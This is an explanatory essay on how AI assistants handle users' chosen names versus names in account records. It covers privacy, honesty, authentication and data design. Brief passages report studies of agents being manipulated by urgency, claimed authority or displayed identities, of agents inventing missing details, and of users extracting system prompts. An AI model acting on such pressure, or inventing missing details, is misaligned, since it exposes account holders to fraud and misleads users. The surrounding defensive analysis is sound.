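Sometimes the assistant doesn't need to resolve the doubt. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, propose that an AI agent should look for one action that would be acceptable whatever the user might plausibly want and, if there is one, take it without asking. For example, a group choosing a flat may not have settled one of its preferences, but if the same flat is best either way, the agent has no reason to ask.

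Using no name often suits every case. "Your order arrives on Thursday" works for Maya, for Daniel, and for Maya borrowing Daniel's account. Leaving the name out is also safest when someone else may see or hear the message, such as in a notification on a locked phone or a spoken reply in a car. In an email, the assistant can leave the sign-off blank.

The assistant should decide whether to use a name by the type of message, not by whether the person's records disagree. If its greetings normally include a name, its greetings to Maya should too. Maya may notice if a shop's assistant greets every other customer by name but not her. Even a rule that applies to everyone can cause trouble if people can see whom it is meant for, as the Indiana school found when it let John Kluge call all his pupils by their surnames.

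When the assistant has to ask a user which name to use, it should leave both names out of the question. If it asks "Should I sign this as Maya or Daniel?", a partner glancing at the screen or a colleague reading a shared chat could see both. The assistant can get the same answer without revealing either name by asking "What name should I put at the end of this email?" For a form, it can ask her to type her name exactly as it appears on the document the bank will check. It should not prefill the box or offer two buttons showing the names. It should ask in the private chat, even if the name will go into a group thread, and leave the draft unsent if she doesn't answer.

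The assistant shouldn't ask Maya why she uses a different name. She may be transgender or in hiding, and her explanation would stay in the chat, and perhaps in memory, where somebody else could find it. The assistant couldn't check the explanation anyway. If it needs to know whether to keep a name from certain readers, it can ask that directly.

US courts have taken a similar view of adults who change their names. News From The States quotes a 1991 New Jersey appeal ruling that an adult may adopt any name unless it is for "a fraudulent, criminal or other illegitimate purpose". A lower court judge had refused a transgender person's application. The exception matters when someone offers a name as proof of who they are, which is a separate issue from what to call them.

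### Six outputs for Maya Reyes

Suppose the assistant knows only what it knew at the start. The account and payment card are in the name of Daniel Reyes, and the user has written "I'm Maya".

| Output | Who sees it | Name to use |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | Whoever is at the screen | Maya, or no name |
| Email to a colleague | The colleague, and anyone they forward it to | Maya, if the colleague already calls her that; otherwise ask |
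| Bank form | Bank staff | The name on the document the bank will check |
| Flight booking | The airline, border officials and anyone who receives the itinerary | The name on the document she will travel with |
| Shared meeting summary | Everyone invited to the meeting | The name people called her in the meeting, and no other |
| Record lookup | The organisation that holds the record | An order or account number; a name only if the search needs one |

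The greeting is the easiest of the six uses. If "Hi Maya" is wrong, the user can say so in the next message. "Hi Daniel" may do more damage, even as an honest mistake. The philosopher Elek Lane argues in *Deadnames and the Philosophy of Language*, a post reprinted by Philosophy News, that a deadname can sting even when the speaker uses it from ignorance or habit. Lane thinks this is because deadnames are taboo words, which hurt whatever the speaker's attitude. If Lane is right, an assistant's lack of hostility does little to prevent the hurt.

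The assistant shouldn't simply copy the name on Maya's card, Daniel Reyes, onto the bank form, because she may have legally changed her name since the bank issued the card. The same doubt applies to the flight booking, where a mistake is more serious because she would miss her flight, whereas the bank can ask for another document later. Messages about the trip can still call her Maya, but the itinerary will show the passenger's name, so the assistant should warn her before she forwards it to friends.

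The meeting summary should use "Maya" if that is what colleagues called her, without adding the software's label, Daniel Reyes, in brackets. If nobody used a name, her role may be enough, as in "the design lead will send the figures". Even if the organiser requested the summary, asking them who Daniel Reyes is would reveal what the assistant is trying to protect, so the assistant should ask Maya or refer to her by role.

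Searching by order number avoids the conflict. If the search accepts only names, the assistant should enter the name in the record rather than the user's chosen name, Maya. It can then reply "I found your order" without stating the customer's name. Neither name establishes that the user is allowed to see the order.

### What a mistake would cost

The email is harder because the assistant must weigh an unlikely but serious harm against a small nuisance. Let *q* be the chance that Maya wants the record name, Daniel Reyes, on this email. Suppose that exposing a name she wanted to hide does 100 units of harm, wrongly using her chosen name does 5, and asking her does 1. These numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

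If the assistant writes Maya, it is wrong with probability *q*, so the expected loss is 5*q*. If it writes Daniel Reyes, it is wrong with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected loss is 100(1 − *q*). Asking has a loss of 1 whichever name is right.

| Chance that she wants the record name (*q*) | Write the chosen name | Ask | Write the record name | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 | 95 | Chosen name |
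| 0.30 | 1.50 | 1 | 70 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 4.50 | 1 | 10 | Ask |
| 0.995 | 4.98 | 1 | 0.50 | Record name |

Using the chosen name is better than asking when 5*q* < 1, that is, when *q* is below 0.20. Using the record name is better than asking when 100(1 − *q*) < 1, that is, when *q* is above 0.99. Between those values, the assistant should ask. If the colleague's last message began "Hi Maya", *q* is probably well below 0.20 and the assistant can use the chosen name. For a first email to someone new, the assistant may have little idea what *q* is.

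Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft calendar assistant that decided in this way. LookOut estimated from an email how likely the user was to want an appointment, then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar, depending on the expected harms and benefits. Horvitz showed that the system should act only above a threshold probability, at which acting and not acting are equally good. If the assistant could not ask Maya anything, this threshold for her email would be 100 ÷ 105, or about 0.95, so it should write Daniel Reyes only if it was more than 95% sure that she wanted that name.

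For the bank form, *q* is the chance that the bank needs the record name, and the losses are different. If the assistant wrongly enters Maya, no document will support the name and the application may fail, so we set that loss at 50. If it enters Daniel Reyes but she has since changed her name legally, she can probably fix the problem by showing proof of the change, so we set that loss at 10. The loss from asking is still 1. The chosen name is now best only when *q* is below 1 ÷ 50, or 0.02, and the record name is best when *q* is above 1 − 1 ÷ 10, or 0.90. If the assistant couldn't ask, the record name would be the better guess from about *q* = 0.17 upwards, compared with 0.95 for the email.

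The figures for the email also apply only if Daniel is the name she wants to hide. For someone like Nico, who is known by the old name and has told few people the new one, using the chosen name is the worse mistake. If the 100 and the 5 are swapped, the chosen name is best only when the probability that the record name is right is below 0.01, and the record name is best when it is above 0.80. An assistant that can't tell which name the person wants to hide should give both mistakes a weight of 100, and ask unless it is at least 99% sure which name to use.

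People can also misread a question. *CAPTURE* allows for this by counting the chance of a wrong answer as a further drawback of asking. If 1% of answers were wrong and the other figures stayed the same, using the chosen name would be best up to about *q* = 0.34, because asking would no longer remove all the risk.

An assistant can estimate *q* only roughly, so the second decimal place is unreliable. The calculation still shows why "probably fine" is enough to justify writing "Hi Maya" but not putting the name Daniel Reyes on an email.

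The assistant can make a mistake easier to correct by showing Maya the draft, including the sender's name, before it sends the email. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, point out that acting first can be better than asking if the user can easily correct the result. Maya can easily change the name in a draft, but not after the email is sent. OpenAI's rules give sending an email as an example of an action that may be irreversible and calls for extra care.

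### Whether this means too many questions

An assistant that asks for a person's name before every email would be annoying. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) gives a simple formula for weighing questions against wrong guesses, in which a user with *n* preferences gets a benefit of *n* − *k* − *B* after *k* questions and *B* wrong guesses. One question therefore reduces the benefit as much as one wrong guess. Asking about a single two-way choice can't be better than guessing unless the answer also helps with other guesses, because even a coin toss is right half the time. However, the formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is reasonable for the tone of an email but not for a hidden name.

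The evidence on whether models ask too much is mixed. Li and colleagues gave models 4,320 puzzles about tasks such as scheduling meetings and choosing flats. GPT-6-Astra made the right kind of decision in 93% of them, and 303 of its 321 errors came in puzzles where it already had enough information to act. So did 468 of Claude-5-Sonnet's 551 errors. Clearer instructions helped in a separate comparison, which paired puzzles that needed a question or other intervention with similar ones that didn't. GPT-6-Astra got both decisions right in 77% of the pairs at first, and in 98% once the prompt spelled out what an answer had to contain.

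*AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews research that found the opposite problem. In one study, ten models asked too few questions, and did so more often as conversations grew longer. In another, agents tended to invent missing details when they used tools. An agent that fills in the passenger's name from a payment card would be making that kind of mistake.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant that asks a question only if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of asking, an approach that seems to help with both problems. On simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did slightly better than an assistant that always asked. Language models played the users, and none of the tasks involved choosing between names, so the size of the improvement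 may be different for that choice.

Under this rule, most people would get few questions. If Robert goes by Bob, neither name can hurt him, so the assistant can pick one without asking. When the assistant does ask Maya which name to use, it can also ask whether her answer applies to all her work email, so she doesn't have to answer again.

### Whether using a chosen name is honest

If an assistant has Daniel Reyes on file and writes "Hi Maya", it doesn't seem to be lying, because a greeting doesn't state a fact. Some people object that it is telling a polite lie. Their objection is more worth considering when the assistant writes about her, as in "Maya finished the report", which does state a fact.

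Lane's post, which first appeared on the Blog of the APA (2025), a site of the American Philosophical Association, considers a case in which Cesario has rejected the name Viola. Someone says "Viola likes yellow", and a friend replies, "That's not true. Cesario likes yellow." Lane offers two explanations for the reply. The first, which Lane says the philosopher Koles pursues, is that a deadname no longer refers to the person who has rejected it, so the original statement was not true. The second, which Lane prefers to explore, is that both speakers know who likes yellow and are arguing about what to call him.

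Philosophers haven't settled which explanation is right, but neither makes "Cesario likes yellow" false. The second fits the problem of exposure better, because if "Daniel Reyes" no longer picked Maya out in any sense, her former partner couldn't find her by searching for that name.

To show that the chosen name is untrue, the objector would need a theory in which only an official name can refer to someone, and the best-known theories don't require that. On Saul Kripke's account, which Baker and Green summarise, a name refers to a person because later uses of it trace back to an occasion when somebody gave them that name, which need not be official.

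A more serious version of the objection is that using a name can imply something the speaker thinks is false. Baker and Green stress that names tell people about gender, religion and family, so someone who thinks Maya is a man may feel that calling her Maya endorses a falsehood. Kukla and Lance would answer that even "she is a woman" is not mainly a factual claim. They compare it to calling someone a friend, which proposes how two people should treat each other rather than reporting a measurement. They add that someone who believes gender is a matter of anatomy can consistently use the words that other people claim for themselves.

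Kukla and Lance's theory is contestable, because many people who say "she is a woman" do intend to describe her, and Kukla and Lance accept that in a few settings, such as a doctor's office, people use such words mainly to describe. But the case for chosen names doesn't depend on their theory, because a name conveys much less about a person than the word "woman" does. A woman called Michael isn't lying when she gives her name, even though it may surprise people.

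Names can still mislead in some settings. Baker and Green discuss a US case about a man whose identity document said Brooks L. Dickerson but whose community knew him as Louie. The court thought official documents naming him as Louie were not seriously misleading. Green also describes students who were confused about who was teaching them after a university's systems displayed Green's former name. In both cases, the name people used was the informative one. That supports writing "Maya" to colleagues who know her as Maya, but a single message to a chatbot doesn't show that anybody does.

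The assistant would be lying if it wrote that the card was under the name Maya Reyes. If a task requires the assistant to say what a record contains, its answer has to match the record.

### Whether it takes a political side

*Transgressing the binary* (Senko and Voigt, 2025) describes deadnaming as part of a wider culture war over gender. A company might therefore hope to stay out of the argument by having its assistant always use the name on the account.

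That policy would not look neutral to Maya, and it would also annoy people who are newly divorced, use pen names or go by nicknames. A more even-handed rule is to use the name each person gives, without asking why. The assistant then doesn't need an opinion on whether Maya is transgender, or on what follows if she is. If she asks for the arguments about sex and gender, it can present them fairly and still call her Maya.

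Critics can fairly reply that a rule may treat everyone alike and still suit one side better. Someone who believes that first names should follow sex at birth loses something under this rule, since the assistant will not help uphold that convention. But they can still choose their own name, and what the assistant calls Maya in her own chat affects them very little. Their objection has more weight when they ask for help with an email in their own voice, because the assistant is then helping them speak, though the interests of the person they are writing about also matter.

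### Whether it corrupts records

Using a person's chosen name in a greeting doesn't change their account record. But an assistant that can edit records might overwrite a verified name with one from a chat, or create a second customer record for Maya Reyes whose orders nobody can match to the first. If a customer asks to be called Maya, the assistant should use that name in conversation, and change her record only if she asks for that and the organisation's rules allow it.

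Keeping an old name everywhere doesn't guarantee consistent records either. When New York University hired Green to teach, its system still linked their Social Security number to the deadname they had used there as a student. The university asked for a court order and new identification, but after Green supplied the order, it said certain fields could not be changed. An unrelated payroll update later changed those fields anyway, and the deadname began to appear with a middle name and in capital letters.

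### Somebody else's former name

Users also write about people who aren't there to ask. The assistant should normally use the name it believes the person goes by now, even for events before they changed it. If a user says that a colleague formerly called Sam now goes by Alex, the assistant should use Alex in a note about last year's project.

Love of All Wisdom's *why we sometimes need to deadname* (2025), a philosophy blog post, accepts that default but argues against a complete ban on using former names. Many of the blogger's friends take part in live role-playing games and may not see each other for years, so when the blogger mentions someone who has transitioned, the listener often doesn't know who it is until the blogger adds the former name. The post recommends using the old name once, if people need it to understand, and then moving on. It compares this to the case of the scholar Maria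 Heim, who published her early articles as Maria Hibbets. Readers need both names to connect her work.

This advice is sensible for a public figure whose former name is widely known and who doesn't mind hearing it. According to the post, Caitlyn Jenner refers to her past self as Bruce. A user looking up her Olympic results will need that name, and the assistant can give it once.

The argument is much weaker for private people. The post weighs hurt feelings against confusion but leaves out the risk of revealing someone's history. "They used to be known as" may be how somebody first learns that a person is transgender, and if an assistant writes it, the message can easily be forwarded. The assistant can usually identify the person another way, such as "the person who ran the spring game with you". Heim's case also differs because changing a surname on marriage rarely puts anyone at risk. Citing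 a transgender scholar under their old name can reveal their history to every reader. The assistant may need the printed name to find the article, but it should cite the author under their current name if it can.

Sometimes the user and the person they are writing about disagree on the name. A father may write about "my daughter Emma" and mention that she wants to be called Ethan. In the chat, the assistant can say "your child". If he then asks for a letter to the child's grandparents, the assistant should first ask him what they already know, because either name could cause trouble that the child will have to live with.

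The assistant should be most careful when a user asks what someone is called now. A person who types "I used to know a Daniel Reyes, what name does he go by these days?" may be an old school friend or the former partner Maya left. The assistant cannot tell which, so it should not connect the old name to the new one, even if it can find the connection. It can offer to help write a message for a mutual friend to pass on, which lets Maya decide whether to reply.

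## Keeping a name request separate from access to an account

An assistant should use a new name as soon as a user writes "call me Maya", because the request only affects how it speaks to them. It needs to authenticate the user, which means checking that they are entitled to use the account, before it moves money in response to a message like "I'm the account holder, so send the refund to my new card". If a user writes "I'm Maya and I need my balance", the assistant should call them Maya right away but withhold the balance until it has checked.

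Granting a false name request does very little harm. If the assistant calls a user Maya when he is really called Kevin, he gains nothing he can use. But if it accepts a false claim to hold the account, the user could empty it. A name is also poor evidence that someone holds the account, because former colleagues, delivery drivers and ex-partners may all know the name Daniel Reyes.

A name request should not change what a person may do with an account. If Maya has already signed in, the assistant shouldn't make her verify her identity again just because the name on her card is Daniel. If she wants a refund sent to a new card, it can ask her to verify her identity again, as it would with any customer. The case is different if she adds "Daniel is my husband", because she has then said that the account belongs to someone else.

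Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, similarly argues that AI agents working together need to judge identity, evidence and permission separately. In a test case from *Beyond Detection* (2026), a staff directory confirms that a contact is a genuine employee, but another record shows that a different team is responsible for the property in question. Maya's husband could likewise be who he says he is and still have no right to her account.

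### What the NIST guidelines say

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues, 2025), also known as SP 800-63-4, gives the current advice of the US standards body NIST. It is for federal agencies, but other organisations can adopt it voluntarily.

The guidelines separate authentication from identity proofing, which establishes who a person is in real life, usually from documents. An organisation chooses a level for each according to the harm a failure could do, so a service may need strong authentication but no proofing. The guidelines allow anonymous or pseudonymous accounts where nobody needs to know a user's real-life identity. If a service needs some personal details, it can accept whatever the user types, provided the potential harm is insignificant. A name used for greetings usually meets that condition.

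Authentication has three levels. The lowest accepts a single factor, such as a password. The middle level requires two different kinds of factor. A password and a PIN don't qualify because both are things the person knows. The highest requires a cryptographic key that cannot be copied off its device and a second factor.

None of these levels depends on a legal name. Suppose Maya opens an account under that name alone and shows no documents. Her phone creates two linked keys, keeps the private one and gives the service the public one. When she returns, the service sends the phone a random number. She unlocks the private key with her fingerprint or a PIN, the phone signs the number, and the service checks the signature against the public key. The service has good evidence that the person who opened the account has come back, though it still hasn't verified who she is. NIST states in its volume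 on authentication that the identifier this process produces may be pseudonymous.

Maya can also sign in through another company, which can give each service a different identifier for her. CSF Tools' *IA-4(8): Pairwise Pseudonymous Identifiers* describes this kind of identifier as unguessable and for use at one particular service. Two shops would then find it harder to combine their records about her.

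Pseudonymous accounts are harder to recover if the owner loses their phone, because the service has no verified identity to compare with a passport. Maya should register a second way to sign in while she still has the first. A bank does have to verify her legal name, but after that it doesn't need her to say it on every call.

### A genuine customer whom the bank refuses

Several transgender customers have described answering a company's security questions correctly and then failing the identity check because of how they sounded. The best-supported account comes from the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. It listened to a recording of a call that Lucy, a trans woman, made to a catalogue shopping company about her balance after returning an item. She answered every security question correctly, but the call handler said that she had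 a male voice and that the account holder was female. The handler asked to speak to the real account holder and hung up when Lucy said that she was the account holder.

Lucy told the ombudsman that she felt unable to go out in public for about a week. The company offered her £25 off her next order. The ombudsman recommended £700, and the company agreed. The ombudsman found that the handler hadn't meant to be rude, but that the pitch of a voice is an unreliable guide to identity, because men's and women's voices overlap and illness, surgery or smoking can change them.

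Other cases rest mainly on what customers said. Drew Dalziel told reporters that Santander had blocked her account for a week because she "sounded like a man", and that she had to borrow money to get by, according to PinkNews' *Trans woman’s bank account blocked because she ‘sounded like a man’* (2017). In the United States, Lizzi Duff sued Peoples Bank after it refused to give her a balance over the phone. She said she had answered all the security questions, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Transgender woman files suit against Peoples Bank for allegedly denying her service*.

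A customer named Ripley told Vice about a phone call in which the name seemed to matter as well as the voice. The call handler asked several times whether he was speaking to the person with Ripley's legal name. Ripley said yes and explained about having a deep voice. The handler then said he couldn't help and that Ripley would have to take two pieces of identification to a branch.

Recording a customer's transition does not always stop a company from misidentifying them, and the record can itself do harm. PinkNews' *Bank ordered to pay compensation after mistaking trans woman for ‘fraud’* (2015) describes a bank that had recorded a woman's transition three years earlier but still concluded from her voice that a man was using her card. A customer of TD, a Canadian bank, told Xtra that after five attempts to get help, she learned that staff had put a note on her accounts, which anyone who opened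 her file could read, saying that she was a transsexual with a deep voice.

These reports don't show how often such refusals happen. The University of Bath's *Transgender consumers can face harm simply by trying to access everyday services* (2026) describes research that included interviews with ten transgender consumers, too few to estimate a rate. It suggests that some cases go unreported because complaining can mean explaining private information repeatedly.

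An AI agent could repeat the call handler's mistake in text. If Maya asks her bank about a blocked payment and the agent replies that it can only speak to Daniel Reyes, it has refused a genuine customer and revealed the name in the record to whoever is asking. It should call her Maya, send an approval request to the banking app on her registered phone, and deal with the payment once she approves the request.

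### A former partner who wants the new name

Now suppose Maya's former partner contacts the same bank. He knew her as Daniel Reyes and suspects she has changed her name. He gives her old address and date of birth and says, "I can't remember which name I put on this account. Could you read it back to me?"

The agent should not read out the name. It should not confirm a guess either, because the caller could try Maya, Mia and Maria in turn until one worked. Replying "that isn't the name we have" also helps the caller, since it rules out a guess and confirms that there is an account. NIST applies the same reasoning in its volume on identity proofing. It tells organisations not to let people who fail proofing work out which of their details were correct, and advises against messages such as one revealing that a Social Security number didn't match. That guidance covers enrolment, but the same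 argument applies equally to a name on a support call.

If an agent looks up an account and says "Thanks, Maya" before authenticating the caller, it reveals the name on the account to someone who may be an impostor. Until the caller is authenticated, the agent should use only the name the caller has given, or no name. If the caller asks to be called Maya, the agent can safely agree as long as it would have accepted Priya or Kevin just as readily. If it accepted only names that matched the record, an impostor could find the right name by guessing.

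The two callers show why some common checks are worse than no check. Suppose the record still lists Daniel Reyes as male and the former partner is a man.

| Check | Maya, asking about her own account | Her former partner |
|---|---|---|
| Caller gives the name in the record | Fails if she says Maya | Passes |
| Voice seems to fit the gender in the record | May fail | Probably passes |
| Security questions | Passes if she remembers the answers | May pass, because he lived with her |
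| Code posted to the address in the record | Fails if the record has her old address | Passes if he still lives there |
| Approval on her registered phone | Passes | Fails, unless he controls the phone |

Only the last check gives the right result for both callers. The Financial Ombudsman Service was right to reject judgements based on the pitch of a caller's voice, but it suggested that the company should have asked further security questions. Lucy had answered hers correctly and still couldn't get her balance. NIST no longer accepts such questions for authentication. In an earlier edition, NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers* explained that they often rely on information that is "private but not secret", so a former partner might know every answer.

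NIST also rules out voice comparison by software. It allows other biometrics, such as fingerprints, only together with a physical device, and requires organizations that follow its guidelines to offer users an alternative. It warns that family members and close associates can intercept codes sent by post, which is a serious risk for someone who has left a violent home.

The approval request also doesn't protect someone whose abuser already controls the account or the phone, and it locks Maya out if she has lost her phone. For people whose documents don't match because of a recent name change, NIST describes a "trusted referee", a trained person who can assess the case. An AI agent should pass Maya to someone like this without first telling her the name in the account records.

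### Callers who use pressure or a title

People who want access they aren't entitled to may claim that they are important or that their request is urgent. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security test for AI agents, includes a supposed VIP who demands an urgent refund and a caller who claims a manager's authority to change an email address. It also includes a genuine customer who completes the check and asks for a refund, so an agent can't handle all three cases correctly by refusing everyone.

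An agent also has to verify a request through a channel the caller doesn't control. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two AI agents recognised a manipulative email and refused to comply. But they confirmed their suspicions through a contact's Discord account, which would have proved nothing if an attacker had taken it over. For the same reason, Maya's bank should send its approval request to the phone she registered earlier, never to a number supplied during the call.

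*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) gives a reason to keep names out of decisions about account access. It tested ways to stop displayed identities from swaying AI agents. Hiding the identities improved 20 of 24 results. Proving that they were genuine made them more persuasive, which increased the final harm in every software setup. The tests did not involve customer accounts, but a familiar name could plausibly sway a support agent in a similar way.

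### Impersonation and abusive names

A user can ask an assistant to call them "Judge Reyes" or "the Prime Minister", and in a private chat this is usually harmless. But the assistant shouldn't treat the title as evidence of who they are, so asking to be called "Dr Reyes" doesn't entitle anyone to a patient's file.

The risk is greater when other people will see the name. A marketplace seller who displays the name "Customer Support" may persuade buyers to hand over their card details, and an email signed with a real tax official's name may frighten someone into paying. The assistant should refuse to help a user pose as a particular person or office to people who would be misled. A plumber who happens to be called Taylor Swift isn't impersonating anyone by signing her invoices, but she would be if she sold concert tickets as the singer.

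Some users will choose a slur or a threat as their name to make the assistant repeat it in every greeting. The assistant can decline to use it, carry on without a name and invite them to pick another. It has no reason to restrict their account for this. It should be slower to object to a name that merely looks rude, because many people have surnames that a crude filter would block.

### Changing the stored record

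How much evidence a request needs depends on what it would change.

| Request | What it changes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| "Call me Maya" | How the assistant speaks in this conversation | None |
| "Save Maya as my preferred name" | A setting that later conversations will use | The user has signed in |
| "Change the legal name on my account" | A verified record | Sign-in, plus whatever proof the organisation's rules require |
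| "Send my refund to another card" | Where money goes | A fresh check, whatever name the person uses |

People should have to sign in to save a preferred name, because otherwise a hostile former partner could restore the deadname, but they shouldn't have to show a passport. NIST similarly lets organisations allow people to edit minor details themselves, but requires organisations to validate changes to the core details used to prove identity, which normally include first and last names. The Bath researchers want customers to be able to update their names without "unnecessary evidence". The two positions are compatible if a company stores the name it uses in greetings separately from the verified name.

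NIST also requires organisations to notify people when their account information changes and to let them report unauthorised access. The notice should say that a name has changed without including the old or new name, since someone else may see the notice on a locked phone.

### Whether easy renaming helps fraud

Fraud teams have reason to worry about names that change easily. A seller with bad reviews may want to start again under a new name, and someone who has stolen an account may want the name on it to match their own card. NIST gives this worry some support by listing credit cards opened under invented names as an example of fraud, and by recommending checks on how long a phone or email account has existed without substantial changes. But this evidence is about false identities and recently altered accounts, and there is little published evidence on how often criminals exploit a change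 of preferred name.

Refusing to change the name in a greeting wouldn't stop many people who want to misuse an account. A thief who has broken into Daniel Reyes's account generally wants to keep looking like Daniel Reyes, so that payments go through and friends reply to messages. A company can also log the date of each name change and tie permissions, reviews and past sanctions to an account number, so that a seller with bad reviews keeps them under any name.

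The worry is justified when a name determines who gets access to something. If a depot releases parcels to anyone whose identity card matches the label, changing the name on the label changes who can collect the parcel. Changing the passenger name on an airline ticket can transfer the ticket to someone else. In these cases, the company should check the change as carefully as it would a payment.

The log also creates a risk, because it links the names that Maya may need to keep apart. Most support staff, and any AI agent answering routine questions, need to know only that a name changed recently. Fraud investigators may need to see both names, and the company should record each time an investigator views them.

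## Writing the rule into data fields, instructions and memory

An instruction to use the right name does little good if the software stores only one name. A model that receives only the line "Customer: Daniel Reyes" will probably write Daniel, however carefully the company worded the instruction. A company should therefore set up its data fields before it writes instructions.

### A record with separate names

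Suppose Maya buys from an online marketplace and also sells her own pots there. The marketplace could store her names like this.

| Field | Value | Who may receive it | Last changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer number | 48213 | All the marketplace's systems | Never |
| Name for address | Maya | The assistant, once she has signed in | 2 December 2026 |
| Name shown to others | Maya R. | Buyers | 2 December 2026 |
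| Legal name | Blank | Nobody | Never |
| Name on payment card | Daniel Reyes | The payment system | 14 March 2024 |

The legal name field is blank because the marketplace has never checked one, and copying Daniel Reyes from the card would record a guess as fact. If tax rules later require sellers to give a legal name, the marketplace can ask for it then.

Each name has its own date, which shows that "Maya" is newer than a 2024 chat summary that mentions Daniel. The list of permitted audiences helps only if the software enforces it. The program that builds Maya's seller page should have no access to the name on her card. If she leaves the public name blank, the page can show "Seller 48213". The ChatGPT user whose plug-ins displayed a deadname may have run into software that filled a blank field with a name from another record.

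Designers can take part of this from FHIR, a standard that hospitals and clinics use to exchange records. FHIR lets a patient have several names and gives each one a code (usual, official, temp, nickname, anonymous, old or maiden). Each name can also have start and end dates. A hospital might store Maya as her usual name and Daniel as her official one, then recode Daniel as old if she changes her name legally. Software that receives the record must check the code, or it could mistake an old name for a current one. But FHIR's name entry has no field for who may see that name, and FHIR's security labels usually apply to a whole record.

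OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "Sign in with" buttons, is less precise. It passes details called claims from the company that holds the account to the site the user is visiting. The claims include a full name for display, a given name, a family name, a nickname and a preferred username, but none of them indicates whether a name is the person's legal name. One last-updated date covers the whole profile, so changing a profile picture can make a ten-year-old name look recent. The standard "profile" request covers all these names, plus gender and date of birth. A site that wants only a nickname can request that claim alone, but its developers have to think of doing so.

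The marketplace could borrow FHIR's codes and dates and add its own list of audiences.

### Keeping the legal name away from the model

A model cannot reveal a name it never received. Once the model has the name, the company depends on it to keep the name out of every email, summary and search query, and models don't follow instructions perfectly. *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between the behaviour developers promise and what their models do. The name can also end up in logs, or be seen by a user who gets the model to repeat its system prompt.

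The model can help with most tasks that require a legal name without seeing the name. If Maya has to complete a tax form, the model can fill in the other boxes and put a placeholder where the name goes. Ordinary software then shows her the form outside the chat, and she types the name as it appears on her document. The software submits the form and sends the model only a confirmation that it is complete.

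The drawback is that a model without access to the name on Maya's passport can't warn her that her flight booking doesn't match it. The company can solve this by having the software compare the two names and return "match" or "no match". It can do less to hide the name on a lease or payslip she uploads, because the model has to read the document to help with it.

### Name settings in current products

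The two name boxes in ChatGPT, Claude and Amazon's Quick let a person keep the name used in greetings separate from the name in the account record, but neither is clearly meant for the name that other people see.

ChatGPT users also change their nickname and display name in different places. The University of Illinois' *ChatGPT, Change Display Name* (2026) tells users to change the display name on OpenAI's Platform site, which is mainly for developers, and to allow up to 15 minutes for it to appear in ChatGPT. Someone who only types "Maya" into the nickname box still has the old account name, which ChatGPT may use.

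Until autumn 2023, users couldn't change the name on their OpenAI accounts. When ntietz asked for a new name on two accounts, the support team advised deleting an account and opening another. OpenAI's own rules made that impossible, because each phone number could verify only two accounts and, according to a help page, deleted accounts still counted. The support team, however, claimed in an email of 24 August that deleting an account would free up the number. Two days after ntietz published a blog post about this, an OpenAI employee arranged new accounts under the right name. By 2 October users could edit the names on their Platform accounts, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT would follow soon.

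Ntietz accepted that OpenAI needed some limit on accounts to prevent abuse. But the limit depended on email addresses and phone numbers, so letting people edit their names would not have given anyone an extra account.

### Levels of authority in OpenAI's Model Spec

Companies that build on OpenAI's models need to know which instructions take priority. OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and introduced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the old version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. The table uses the levels OpenAI set out in 2025 and adds examples about names.

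| Level | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec, and nobody can override it | A rule against exposing private information |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in a message to the model | An instruction to use names less often |
| Developer | The company that builds the product | "Greet customers by the name on file" |
| User | The person in the conversation | "Call me Maya" |
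| Guideline | Weaker defaults in the Spec, which context can override | A default tone for greetings |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text and the assistant's own messages | An email that opens "Dear Daniel" |

A shop's system prompt counts as a developer message here because OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own instructions. The bottom row matters when an assistant has already used the wrong name. If it wrote "Hi Daniel" in its first reply, that is no reason to use the name again.

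Two changes in the new version affect names. According to Mowshowitz, the description of root rules now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information. A new subsection called "consider context carefully" covers how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adapt to a user's history without letting it override the details of a request or giving away private information. On that reading, the name Daniel in Maya's old chats is context that shouldn't override the request "call me Maya".

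Mowshowitz reports that the model should cover all its bases, where it can, when a request is ambiguous, which might mean answering both readings of a tax question. Applied to names, this guidance could also lead the model to write "Daniel Reyes (Maya)", which reveals the link that Maya may want to hide.

The Spec describes OpenAI's aims. The company concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it, and KIberblick's *OpenAI's Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that only practical use can show how closely they follow it.

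### Operators and users in Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement than on ranked rules. It distinguishes operators, the companies that build products on Claude, from users. Claude should treat an operator's instructions roughly as an employee treats those of a fairly trusted employer, and follow unusual ones if they could plausibly have a legitimate business reason. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets. Claude should give users the trust due to an adult member of the public. It should treat documents and search results as information, even when they contain instructions.

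Claude usually can't check what people tell it about themselves. Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the response that works best across that group. It should also be more careful with claims that would allow riskier behaviour.

Neither company's framework, as described here, directly settles the Reyes case, so what follows is inference. Under OpenAI's levels, the line "Customer: Daniel Reyes" in a system prompt is data, not an instruction, so it doesn't conflict with "call me Maya", and the model should use Maya. Claude should reach the same answer by considering everyone who might type "I'm Maya" to a shop's assistant. Nearly all of them just want to be called Maya. A request to change the delivery address would require better evidence.

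### When a company orders the use of record names

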